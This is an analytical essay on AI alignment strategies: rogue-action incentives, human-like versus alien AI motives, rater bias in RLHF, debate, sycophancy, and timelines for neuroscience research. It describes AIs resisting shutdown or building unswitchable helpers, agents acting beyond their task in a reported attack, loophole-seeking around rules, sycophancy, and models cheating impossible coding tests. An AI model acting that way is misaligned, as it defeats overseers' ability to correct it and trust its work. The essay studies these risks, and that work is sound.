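where p is its chance of success, A is what power is worth to it, F is the cost of failure, I is its aversion to the means and S is the value of its best permitted option. Suppose A is 100, F is 50, I is 20 and S is 10. The AI then goes rogue only if its chance of success is above about 53%. Carlsmith complains that Yudkowsky and Soares treat taking over as practically free, so that even a little ambition is enough. He thinks developers can keep p low for AIs of intermediate ability, and make I large.

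None of these quantities has to come from a human-like motive. Carlsmith puts most of his hope in motives that concern actions rather than outcomes. An AI with a rule against lying would refuse to tell a lie now even if refusing meant it would tell five later. An AI that simply follows instructions would obey an order that led to it being switched off, even though it could then obey no more orders.

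Carlsmith thinks an AI's motives for rejecting rogue actions can be slightly wrong without much harm. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty, a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. This AI might still refuse to deceive anyone in the cases that matter, just as two honest people can disagree about odd hypothetical lies and both be trustworthy. Image classifiers also recognise most new pictures of cats, although they don't see cats as we do. Recognising a cat takes a less accurate concept than designing the most cat-like picture possible, and Carlsmith thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising a cat.

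The comparison with classifying cats is too reassuring, because the pictures usually aren't chosen to fool the classifier. When someone is trying to fool it, a tiny change to a photograph can be enough. An AI with a long-term goal and a rule against lying has a reason to search for plans that its concept of lying doesn't quite cover, so it could act as an attacker against its own rule. For example, an AI that won't lie to gain power may find a way to gain it without lying. Carlsmith recognises this danger, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem.

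Something like this may have happened in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people into giving them access, but did other things clearly outside their task. It is hard to tell from this whether they were looking for a way around the rule or had learned it too narrowly.

An AI that gives too little weight to its rule against lying will lie when enough is at stake. But if the rule has absolute weight, the AI may put all its effort into avoiding any chance of a lie and be useless for anything else. Carlsmith therefore favours a large but finite weight, though nobody knows how to choose one that will still be right when the AI has more options.

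Carlsmith makes a good case that strange motives need not be fatal, though he calls the prospect of relying on them "extremely scary". He hopes that AIs that follow instructions about as well as those of 2025 could do enough alignment research that people wouldn't have to trust an alien superintelligence. The attack on Hugging Face, which came later, makes that level of obedience look less reassuring.

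### What resemblance would buy

The best reason to want a human-like AI is that people have spent their lives predicting one another. We know roughly what an honest person will do in a situation that is new to both of us. We would have to test schmonesty in each new case, and Carlsmith accepts that this extra uncertainty is a real disadvantage.

We also have institutions for dealing with people who behave badly. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* argues that human-like AIs would understand our ethics very well but couldn't be relied on to obey it "if push comes to shove". If their abilities were also roughly human, the police would have a fair chance of catching any that broke the law. Resemblance is therefore most useful for AIs that are no more capable than we are, which are the ones we need to worry about least.

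Byrnes argues more generally that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. But people have so far had other people to restrain them, and rulers without that restraint have a poor record. The argument is therefore not very reassuring unless an AI would resemble us in its circumstances as well as its motives.

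The case against resemblance is that human motives include ambition, resentment and a wish to stay alive, and a tool needs none of them. Natural selection gave us a fear of death because our ancestors had to survive to reproduce. No such process shaped LLMs, though they were trained on a great deal of text by people who feared death.

However, leaving out a motive doesn't always remove the behaviour. An AI with a week's work to do has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes, even if it doesn't fear death, and it may seek money or computing power because these help with almost any task. Resentment is different, because an AI built without it would have no obvious reason to develop it. The argument for building an AI unlike us is therefore stronger for resentment than for self-preservation.

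### OpenAI, Microsoft and the human simulator

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with Carlsmith that AI is alien but draws a different conclusion. He says that because machine intelligence comes from such a different process than human intelligence, we can't assume that it follows human principles by default or extends them to new situations as people would. He distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do what it was asked) from value alignment (whether it acts on good principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict). He considers value alignment more important in the long run, and thinks an aligned AI should have honesty, integrity and "love for humanity".

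Pachocki therefore wants an alien mind to have some of the best human motives. By his account, current training methods are far from achieving this. Rewarding a model for following written principles works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. Drawing on the good characters a model learned about in pretraining is also fragile, because later training on very hard tasks can teach it to compromise its principles to reach the goal. Neither method requires understanding how love works in people, but someone who thinks these methods will keep failing has a reason to study it.

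Microsoft has put more emphasis on keeping its AI systems firmly under human control and not having them act on their own. Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* as a draft for public consultation on 14 September 2026. The 37-page document is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026).

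Staying under human control is a behavior, and a model could do it from any motive or none, so it is easier to test than love for humanity. But writing a code does not make a model follow it, so Microsoft still has to answer Carlsmith's question of what will restrain a model when it finds a useful action that the code doesn't clearly forbid.

At the other extreme, Biddulph's *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI* (2026) proposes avoiding alien minds by building an AI that does whatever a particular human would do. Pretrained LLMs already imitate people roughly, and he thinks a bit more training could make one imitate a single person reliably. The simulator would be much faster and cheaper than the person, and could run as many copies. He says it would be, in some sense, "trivially aligned" to that person.

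A perfect copy of Alice would share her desires, which may include living in her own house and spending her own money, and the copy might feel as entitled to both as she does. The outcome for everyone else would depend on whether Alice was a good person to copy. Biddulph himself warns that powerful simulators could be very harmful and destabilising.

It would also be hard to show that the copy was accurate where it matters. An earlier version of the idea, *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, assumes a machine so like a given person that no detector using up to 10³⁰ computing operations could tell their outputs apart, over perhaps a year of ordinary life. It proposes building a superintelligence from large organisations of such machines. But a year of ordinary life wouldn't show how the copy would behave on learning that it is one of a million copies and can outthink everyone it knows.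 The real person has never been in that situation either, so there would be nothing to compare the copy with.

Biddulph's discussion also assumes that all the most capable AIs are pure simulators. Developers would have to avoid training them further with reinforcement learning, even though it could make them more capable, because it could also make them less human. This proposal is the most human-like of the group, but it needs little neuroscience because it relies on records of what someone says and does and doesn't require knowing why.

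### Two ways to accept being switched off

To see how these positions differ, suppose two AIs are each halfway through a week's work when their operator decides to switch them off. In an ordinary test they behave identically, but they stop for different reasons. One has an instruction to stop and doesn't count being off as a loss. The other would rather finish, but it is loyal to its operator and respects her decision.

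If the off switch developed a fault, the loyal AI would report it, because its operator would want a working switch. The indifferent AI might do nothing unless its instructions covered faults. It might also write a helper program that can't be switched off, if nobody had told it not to. Indifference alone doesn't rule out such programs, though Carlsmith thinks a good enough solution would.

The loyal AI is more worrying when it disagrees with its operator. Suppose it is monitoring a patient and knows that the backup monitor has failed. If its operator told it to stop, it might refuse, and most of us would be glad. But an AI that overrides its operator for her own good can also do so when it is wrong. Carlsmith describes a related problem with AIs that defer because they are unsure what their operator wants. Such an AI has a reason to find out, perhaps by scanning her brain, and may stop deferring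 once it thinks it knows.

Both the loyal AI and the indifferent one would stay under human control, as Microsoft wants, as long as the off switch worked and the loyal AI didn't think it knew better. Pachocki wants future AIs to hold human values even when they think no one is supervising them, which is closer to loyalty. A simulated human would probably be neither loyal nor indifferent, because most people would object strongly to being switched off.

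Indifference looks like the better choice for an AI that people can still supervise. An indifferent AI's failures are mostly gaps in its instructions, which developers can find and fill. The loyal AI fails when it is confident, and it may have more reason to be confident as it becomes more capable. Indifference helps less in situations nobody foresaw, where the case for loyalty is much stronger. Anyone who wants to build a loyal AI would benefit from learning what stops human loyalty from turning into meddling or, after a betrayal, into resentment.

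Carlsmith raises the possibility that advanced minds strongly tend to want to do their own thing, so developers would always have to fight this tendency to keep them obedient. But most of our examples of minds that resent taking orders are human, so this may be another case of expecting machines to be like people. The risk that any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to resist control doesn't depend on that comparison.

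Even an indifferent AI has to understand us in one respect. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that AIs will meet philosophical questions that people can't answer for them, including how to extend our concepts to new cases. For example, if an AI runs as a thousand copies and its operator stops one, has she shut the AI down? The AI may be able to work out what we would say, but Carlsmith is more concerned with whether it would be disposed to go by our answer. Psychologists could help test this by putting the same unfamiliar cases to people and AIs and finding where their answers differ.

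## Studying the people who train and supervise AI

Psychology could help with alignment even if AI systems had nothing in common with people, because people train these systems and check what they do. The argument is short:

1. What an AI system learns depends on human judgements of its behaviour.
2. Those judgements contain systematic errors, and training passes some of the errors on.
3. Research on human judgement can find these errors and reduce them.

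The differences between brains and AI systems don't affect this argument. Its third step applies findings about people in psychology experiments to people who rate AI. This could still fail, since a researcher may know a lot about how people choose between two gambles but very little about how they choose between two long computer programs.

Studying raters is also less ambitious than Byrnes's plan to copy social instincts. If raters never made mistakes, good behaviour would always get the most reward, but a model could still behave well for many reasons, including a goal of pleasing whoever is watching.

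### How training magnifies a small bias

The formula that turns raters' choices into scores in RLHF is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and choose the wrong one 60% of the time. The gap between the two scores is then

r(wrong) − r(right) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If training finds the best possible trade-off between score and penalty,

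odds of the wrong answer afterwards = odds beforehand × e^(gap/β).

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before training will give the wrong one about 98% of the time afterward.

The model becomes much more biased than the raters because training pushes it towards whichever answer scores higher, rather than towards matching how often they chose each answer. With a penalty of β = 1, it would give the wrong answer 60% of the time, as the raters did, but a penalty that large would also prevent most of the improvements developers want.

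Hiring more raters with the same bias would only give a more precise estimate of the 60% error rate. Taking the majority verdict of three raters would make things worse if they err independently, because the majority would be wrong 64.8% of the time and a model trained on those verdicts would be wrong 99.8% of the time. But if better instructions reduced the raters' error rate from 60% to 45%, the model's error rate would fall from 98% to about 12%. Small improvements in human judgement can therefore greatly reduce a model's errors when raters are close to evenly split.

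Real training stops short of the best trade-off, so the effect on any one answer may be smaller. But a reward model that has learned to reward confidence may also do so on questions no rater saw. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) objects to fitting AI to observed human behaviour partly because doing so builds in human biases. That is a good reason not to copy people's choices uncritically, and also a reason to find out which biases they have.

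### The case in 2019 and in 2026

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that if people answered every question about their values reliably, the only remaining uncertainties would be about machine learning. But people are biased, lack specialist knowledge and can't think through very complicated problems. Some right answers also differ from place to place, such as how much of a stranger's money it is fair to return in an economic game. Irving and Askell announced that OpenAI was hiring social scientists to study these problems.

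They concentrated on debate, in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. Suppose an assistant has to recommend either Alaska or Bali for your holiday. One AI points out that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. You could follow this exchange even if you would never have thought of the passport yourself. The hope is that honest arguments win when both sides argue as well as possible, because an opponent can expose a lie.

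Debate could also amplify a judge's faults. A judge who enjoys having a prejudice confirmed would reward the AI that confirmed it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works for judges above some level of ability and fails for those below it, but they didn't know whether most people are above that level. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", similar to the amateurs who repeatedly forecast world events better than their peers.

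AI systems of the time couldn't debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people in all the roles. In one informal game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the individual pixels they revealed. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could also catch the liar by demanding a list of details within 15 seconds, which might not work on an AI.

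They also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science. In one, even the layperson who was present believed the liar, because the honest debater hadn't noticed a misunderstanding about the question. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. These trials are far too small to show that debate works, but they suggest that its format matters.

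Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, made the argument more broadly in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026). They point out that people curate training data, express preferences, audit finished systems and oversee agents at work. They call the psychology of these judgements "strikingly under-examined" and identify five bottlenecks in human supervision.

**Biased and context-sensitive judgement.** *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by some of the same researchers, notes that irrelevant alternatives can change which of two options people prefer. A rater who narrowly prefers a short summary to a long one might switch to the long one after seeing a third summary that is equally long but worse. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, discuss studies in which people did not always judge humans and AI systems the same way, so asking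 what a person should do may not reveal what people want an AI system to do.

**Plural and contested values.** Some patients want a blunt prognosis and others a gentle one. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a single moderate answer can conceal clusters of people with incompatible values. Training can also make a minority's view disappear. If 70% of raters prefer the blunt answer, then by the arithmetic above, a model that starts at even odds ends up giving that answer more than 99.9% of the time. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, therefore treats the whole process, from ratings to trained model, as a way of combining people's judgements, much like a voting system. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment research hardly addresses whose values it means.

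**Limited attention and throughput.** If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and ten are harmful, an auditor who checks one random action a minute for eight hours will miss all ten on most days. Automated filters can pick out suspicious actions, but *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, says auditors may still see almost only harmless cases, which makes it hard to stay alert.

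Raters have a limited ability to reason about counterfactuals. For example, if a woman asks an AI whether to confront her brother about a debt, a rater would have to know what would happen after each of two replies to know which is better. Even someone who followed up a month later would learn the result of only one.

People may lack the expertise to check an AI's answer. They often can't tell from reading a program whether it will run, and judging whether an injury was due to medical malpractice may take knowledge of both medicine and law. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when tasks are this hard to supervise, human approval doesn't indicate that an answer is correct.

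Money helps with some of these bottlenecks more than others. A developer can hire more or better-qualified auditors, but extra raters won't settle a disagreement about values, and nobody can hire an expert in something that only the AI understands.

### People as judges of debates

In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges to answer questions about a story they hadn't read, after hearing a debate between people who had. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they instead heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar experiment in 2024. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

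These gains are large, but debate does not always help. A 2022 experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that single-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) conclude from this literature that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not.

In the reading experiments that went well, the debaters' advantage over the judge was that they had read a text, and they could quote it. A very capable AI's advantage may instead be that it reasons better than the judge, and then there may be no passage to quote. UK AISI describes earlier OpenAI studies in which dishonest human debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by building arguments whose flaws were hard to find. If one step in a hundred is wrong, an honest opponent may be sure that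 the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake.

Researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with ambiguity, but later experiments, including Michael's, didn't use it. A 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate is meant, in theory, to avoid some hard-to-find flaws, but UK AISI lists testing it with people as future work. So the evidence supports debate about checkable facts much more than debate about long chains of reasoning.

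### Rewarding flattery

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a clear example of how training can exploit a human weakness. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that reward models, which learn from people's choices, sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too.

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were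 more willing to use it again.

A developer who trained on those ratings would get a more sycophantic model. Greater expertise wouldn't solve this, because the participants already knew more about their own quarrels than anyone else did. It might help to have strangers rate the advice, since they have no stake in being told that the user was right. But strangers know less about the situation, so using them could reduce the bias while making the raters' lack of knowledge worse.

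### Help from AI assistants

If people can't judge an AI's work unaided, another AI might help them. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People working with the model found about as many bugs as it found alone but reported fewer that didn't exist, so their contribution was mostly to filter out false alarms.

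In the largest recent test, Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI was lying or whether an agent's plan was safe, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. Without help, that answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. But people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

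The team tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, completed the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| Human accuracy | Suggestions from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the AI had got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
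| Questions the AI had got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Recognising detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% → 81.2% | 89.7% → 84.9% |

Overall scores barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes, and correcting mistakes is the main reason to involve them. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Its reasons for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive.

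Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The assistants also worked without internet search, while the models answering alone had it for two of the eight sets of questions. For one set, the unassisted group mistakenly included older ratings, which gave it about seven votes per question instead of three. Larger panels tend to be more accurate, and the extra votes were enough to reverse the apparent effect of the assistance. The team found the error and removed those ratings.

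Splitting up a task can also make supervisors miss what they are looking for. Shi and colleagues describe an earlier study by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues in which subtasks helped with factual questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks drew people's attention to a conversation's topic and away from whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

### Whether people will still be the raters

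Human raters already do less of the work in training AI. Methods such as Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, reduce the need for people to label each case, and developers score many mathematics and programming tasks automatically. If this continues, research on paid raters could improve a part of training that developers will soon stop using.

People still write the principles that AI raters apply, and decide whether those raters are any good. A few dozen people may write principles that a model then applies millions of times, so a mistake in one principle matters far more than a tired rater's mistake about one answer. Psychologists might therefore do more good by studying how groups draft and test such principles than by improving the rating of individual answers.

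In a further reply, the post *Human-AI Complementarity*, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that human values keep changing, and that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what those values are. Changing values are a good reason to keep consulting people. But the claim about accuracy is too strong, because people can be wrong about what they would want after thinking it over. Cheng's participants, for example, gave the highest ratings to advice that made them less willing to mend their own relationships.

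Another reason to keep people involved is that a second AI is more likely than a person to miss what the first one missed. In Shi and colleagues' study, Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes had a correlation of 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between people's mistakes and either model's. But the team deliberately chose tasks that models found difficult, and left out several on which a model already scored about 95% or more, including one on finding hidden backdoors in code. People may have little to add on tasks like those.

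### Why so few remedies

Psychologists have documented anchoring, overconfidence and deference to machines for decades, but this work has not given AI developers a remedy known to work at scale. Seven years after Irving and Askell's call, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* still describes the field's role in developing frontier AI as limited. UK AISI's agenda lists four sensible ideas as open questions: giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's answers, letting raters talk to one another and allowing them more time.

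Some early results are disappointing. Shi and colleagues tried to use confidence to decide whether to trust the people or the AI on each question. Across 260 combinations of methods and tasks, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always trusting whichever was better overall, the people or the AI. Agreement among the human raters was a weak sign that they were right, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

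Defenders can fairly say that few people have tried. The Alignment Project, which UK AISI helps fund, has more than £27 million for alignment research, but that has to cover many subjects besides cognitive science. Irving and Askell noted that alignment researchers have an advantage over most social scientists, who want to understand how people behave in everyday life. A developer can choose the judges, train them, change the question or decide not to use human answers on subjects where people do badly.

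Changing what raters see may be the best place to start. In a fact-checking study by Rishub Jain and colleagues, people relied on AI more sensibly when it showed them search results and evidence without its verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see any advice. Both changes are easy to make, and researchers could test them together by randomly assigning raters to each format, including some confident AI mistakes, and counting how many the raters catch.

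## Whether the results could arrive in time

Researchers can change what raters see and measure the effect within weeks. Finding the brain circuits behind sympathy and turning them into a reward function would take years, and by then developers might already have built the AI it was meant for. Whether such work deserves funding depends on its chance of success, on how soon success would come, and on what the same people and money could achieve elsewhere. Roughly,

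value = p × q × B − H.

p is the chance that a project produces a finding developers can use, and q is the chance that the finding comes before the AI it is meant for. B is the good the finding would then do, and H is the project's expected harm, for example from helping someone build a dangerous AI sooner. The project is worth funding if its value per dollar is higher than that of the best alternative.

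### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a successful project takes 5 to 15 years, with every duration in that range equally likely. Suppose also that the AI arrives within 5 years with probability 0.5, in 5 to 15 years with probability 0.3, and later with probability 0.2. Within each of the first two periods, every arrival date is equally likely.

| When the AI arrives | Probability | Chance the finding comes first | Same, if research takes half as long |
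|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| In 5 to 15 years | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Later | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall (q) | | 0.35 | 0.54 |

If the AI arrives in 5 to 15 years, the research has an even chance of finishing first, because both dates are equally likely to fall anywhere in that ten-year period. Halving the research time raises q, the overall chance that the research finishes before the AI arrives, from 0.35 to about 0.54. Nearly all the remaining risk is that the AI arrives within five years, in which case even the faster project would usually finish too late.

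A project that delivers after one year would have a q of 0.9. At the same cost and with the same chance of success, the slower project would need to do about 2.6 times as much good to be equally valuable. People who want to copy social instincts can reasonably argue that it would do that much, since an AI that cared about people would be worth far more than slightly better ratings. But their project is probably also less likely to succeed, because a brain design has to overcome more obstacles.

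Developers would also need time to test a finding and build it into their systems. If that took two years, q would fall from 0.35 to about 0.30.

The single deadline in this example is a simplification. Better instructions for raters could improve each new model, so they would still be useful if they came a year late. But a reward function for an AI that could escape human control has to be ready before anyone builds that AI.

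### Mapping five brains

Marblestone and Payne propose that the US Congress give the National Science Foundation $30 million a year for five years to map the wiring of five small-mammal brains. Of the $150 million total, about $50 million would pay for microscopes, robots and data storage, and the rest for running costs. Both proposers have a stake in the idea. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, and Payne runs one of its organisations, E11 Bio, which is trying to make brain mapping ten times cheaper.

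They chose the animals for their contrasting social instincts. The brains would come from a male and a female laboratory mouse; a prairie vole, which forms monogamous pairs; a tree shrew, which is highly territorial; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies. Comparing them could show which reward circuits the species share and which are associated with a particular way of life. However, voles differ from mice in many ways besides monogamy, and with only one brain from each species except the mouse, it would be hard to tell differences between species from differences between individuals. The maps would suggest hypotheses that researchers would have to test in living animals.

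The schedule is ambitious. The programme would release a pilot map of ten cubic millimetres of tissue, about 2% of a mouse brain, in the first year, and a map of a whole mouse brain by the end of the second.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project have published forecasts to compare this with. In their scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding work and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and in July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. In the February post, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after full automation, and Lifland about two.

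If the brain-mapping programme started in January 2027, the dates would compare like this:

| Year | Brain-mapping programme | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Installs microscopes and releases the pilot map | |
| 2028 | Completes the male mouse | |
| 2029 | Labels reward circuits and opens an online viewer to AI companies | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding |
| 2030 | Adds three more species and invites alignment researchers to search for steering circuits | Superintelligence, if Kokotajlo's medians are right |
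| 2031 | Finishes the datasets | Lifland's median for full automation of coding falls around here |

On Kokotajlo's forecast, the organised search for useful circuits would begin in about the year that superintelligence arrived. Lifland's forecast leaves a few years between the first maps and superintelligence, which might be enough if the circuits turned out to be simple. Both forecasts are medians, so each leaves an even chance that superintelligence arrives later, and the maps could still be in time. But even if the programme stays on schedule, it ends with maps of small mammals' brains. Someone would still have to work out what the circuits do, turn that into a reward function and show that it made an AI safer.

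Other evidence points to rapid progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, found that the length of tasks AI can complete (measured by how long they take a person) was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The analysis suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), even with growth expected to slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the doubling time at about four months, or about eightfold growth a year.

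AI companies also now use AI for much of their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of this work AI does. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

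Leading a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make the whole a quarter faster. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) addresses speed more directly. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI's own help was much of the reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily derive a date from this estimate. But it suggests that someone planning a ten-year project should not assume AI will keep advancing at its past speed.

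### If AI takes longer than expected

Forecasts of AI have often been wrong, and slow projects are most useful if AI arrives later than currently forecast. In the illustrative example, if the AI hasn't arrived after five years, a brain project that started at the beginning would then have a 70% chance of finishing before the AI arrives. A project that waited those five years to see what happened would have at most a 48% chance. Uncertainty about how long we have is therefore a reason to start some slow research now.

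A project that takes a year still helps if AI arrives late, and it can be repeated or improved several times before then. So the possibility that AI arrives late isn't a reason to give slow research most of the money.

Funders can also stop partway. By the end of its second year, the brain-mapping programme would have cost about $60 million, and Congress would know whether it had produced a complete mouse connectome. Congress could then look at AI forecasts again and decide whether to continue. If it stopped the programme, the equipment and any mouse map would still be useful to medicine. Marblestone and Payne expect such maps to help researchers understand autism, schizophrenia and depression.

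The medical benefits also matter because they could attract funding meant for brain research. Mapping reward circuits takes very little away from AI safety if the money would otherwise pay for other brain research, but much more if it would pay for alignment researchers. Hiring a microscope engineer is also less likely to take someone away from alignment than hiring an AI researcher.

### If LLMs plateau

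Byrnes gives two reasons to prepare for brain-like AI. The diplomatic one is that nobody yet knows which kind of algorithm will lead to AGI, so safety researchers should prepare for several, and far fewer of them are preparing for brain-like AI than for LLMs. The undiplomatic one is that he guesses LLMs will plateau before reaching AGI. In that case LLMs would keep getting more useful as tools but would never be able to manage without people, and the brain-like AI he is preparing for would come later.

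A plateau would greatly change the timing. If the probabilities in the example were 0.2 for AI arriving within five years and 0.5 for it taking more than 15, q would be 0.65 instead of 0.35. A plateau would also make the research more relevant, because the research is about the kind of AI that would come next.

When Byrnes made this argument at the end of 2025, he admitted that LLMs hadn't plateaued yet and joked that they would any day now. They didn't plateau in 2026. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces a revision of his series on the subject, says that a focus on benchmarks hides large gaps in LLMs' ability to plan and act on their own over long periods. But the length of tasks LLMs can complete is largely a measure of that ability, and it has been growing quickly. Byrnes could reply that these tasks have clear goals, unlike founding a company or running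 a country. He may be right that LLMs will struggle with those, but the gap he describes has been shrinking.

An LLM plateau might also be shorter than he expects. Models that lead a quarter of a company's AI research could help people find the brain's learning algorithm, even if they could never run the world themselves.

His diplomatic argument is stronger because it holds even if a plateau is unlikely. If there is even a one in ten chance that brain-like AI will come first, it makes sense for a few people to prepare for it. Byrnes also expects such an AI to become superintelligent very quickly once it works, which would leave little time for research started at that point.

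### Using what is already known

Some neuroscience can be useful without new discoveries about the brain. Byrnes turned from neuroscience to alignment in 2025 because he sensed diminishing returns from studying the brain further and wanted to apply what he already knew. But his 2026 notes on social drives still lack a detailed model of human emotions.

The company AE Studio similarly put more effort into alignment itself as it came to expect advanced AI sooner. It had planned to use profits from its consulting business to develop brain-computer interfaces, hoping that people with enhanced abilities would be better at solving alignment. Its self-other overlap training left many questions open, but it produced results long before a brain-computer interface could have made anyone a better alignment researcher.

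This is a good reply for small experiments that borrow an idea from the brain, but it doesn't help proposals that depend on facts nobody has discovered. It also suggests that people who want quick results should often stop doing neuroscience, as Byrnes and AE Studio largely did.

### Whether AI will speed up neuroscience

AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper. With older methods, correcting software's tracing of the neurons in a single mouse brain would have taken hundreds of years of human labour. Marblestone and Payne attribute the fall in the likely cost of a connectome to better tracing networks, along with new microscopes and chemistry.

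How much this shortens a whole project depends on the stages that AI can't speed up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast,

new time / old time = (1 − f) + f/s.

Suppose half of a ten-year project is tracing neurons and analysing data, and AI makes that half ten times as fast. The project still takes five and a half years. The other half might include breeding animals, training them and waiting to see how they behave, and better software doesn't shorten the time a mouse takes to mature.

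AI also speeds up AI research. If it doubled the speed of both fields, the time until each date in the example would halve and q would stay at 0.35. The reply therefore works only if neuroscience speeds up more than AI does, and the trends suggest the opposite. The 2024 NeuroAI roadmap estimated that electrical recording capacity doubles every 5.2 years and imaging capacity every 1.6 years, while AI computing power doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over five years, that would mean about twice as much electrical recording, nine times as much imaging, and between 64 and 1,000 times as much AI computing. The roadmap conceded that neuroscience had so far moved far too slowly to affect AI development in time.

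A more serious difficulty is knowing whether to believe the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Tracing a neuron is fairly crisp, because researchers can check the result against electron microscope images. Deciding whether a circuit is the source of sympathy is fuzzier. Deciding whether a reward function based on that circuit would make a superintelligent AI safe is fuzzier still, and nobody can safely test it.

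The paper argues that people's judgement on the hardest fuzzy tasks is systematically flawed, so research AIs trained on that judgement will make mistakes that people tend to miss. Training for approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AIs may also make mistakes that no human would make, such as naming the file for a secret test of scheming in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. These mistakes could happen even if the AIs weren't trying to deceive anyone. Errors are already common on hard tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks.

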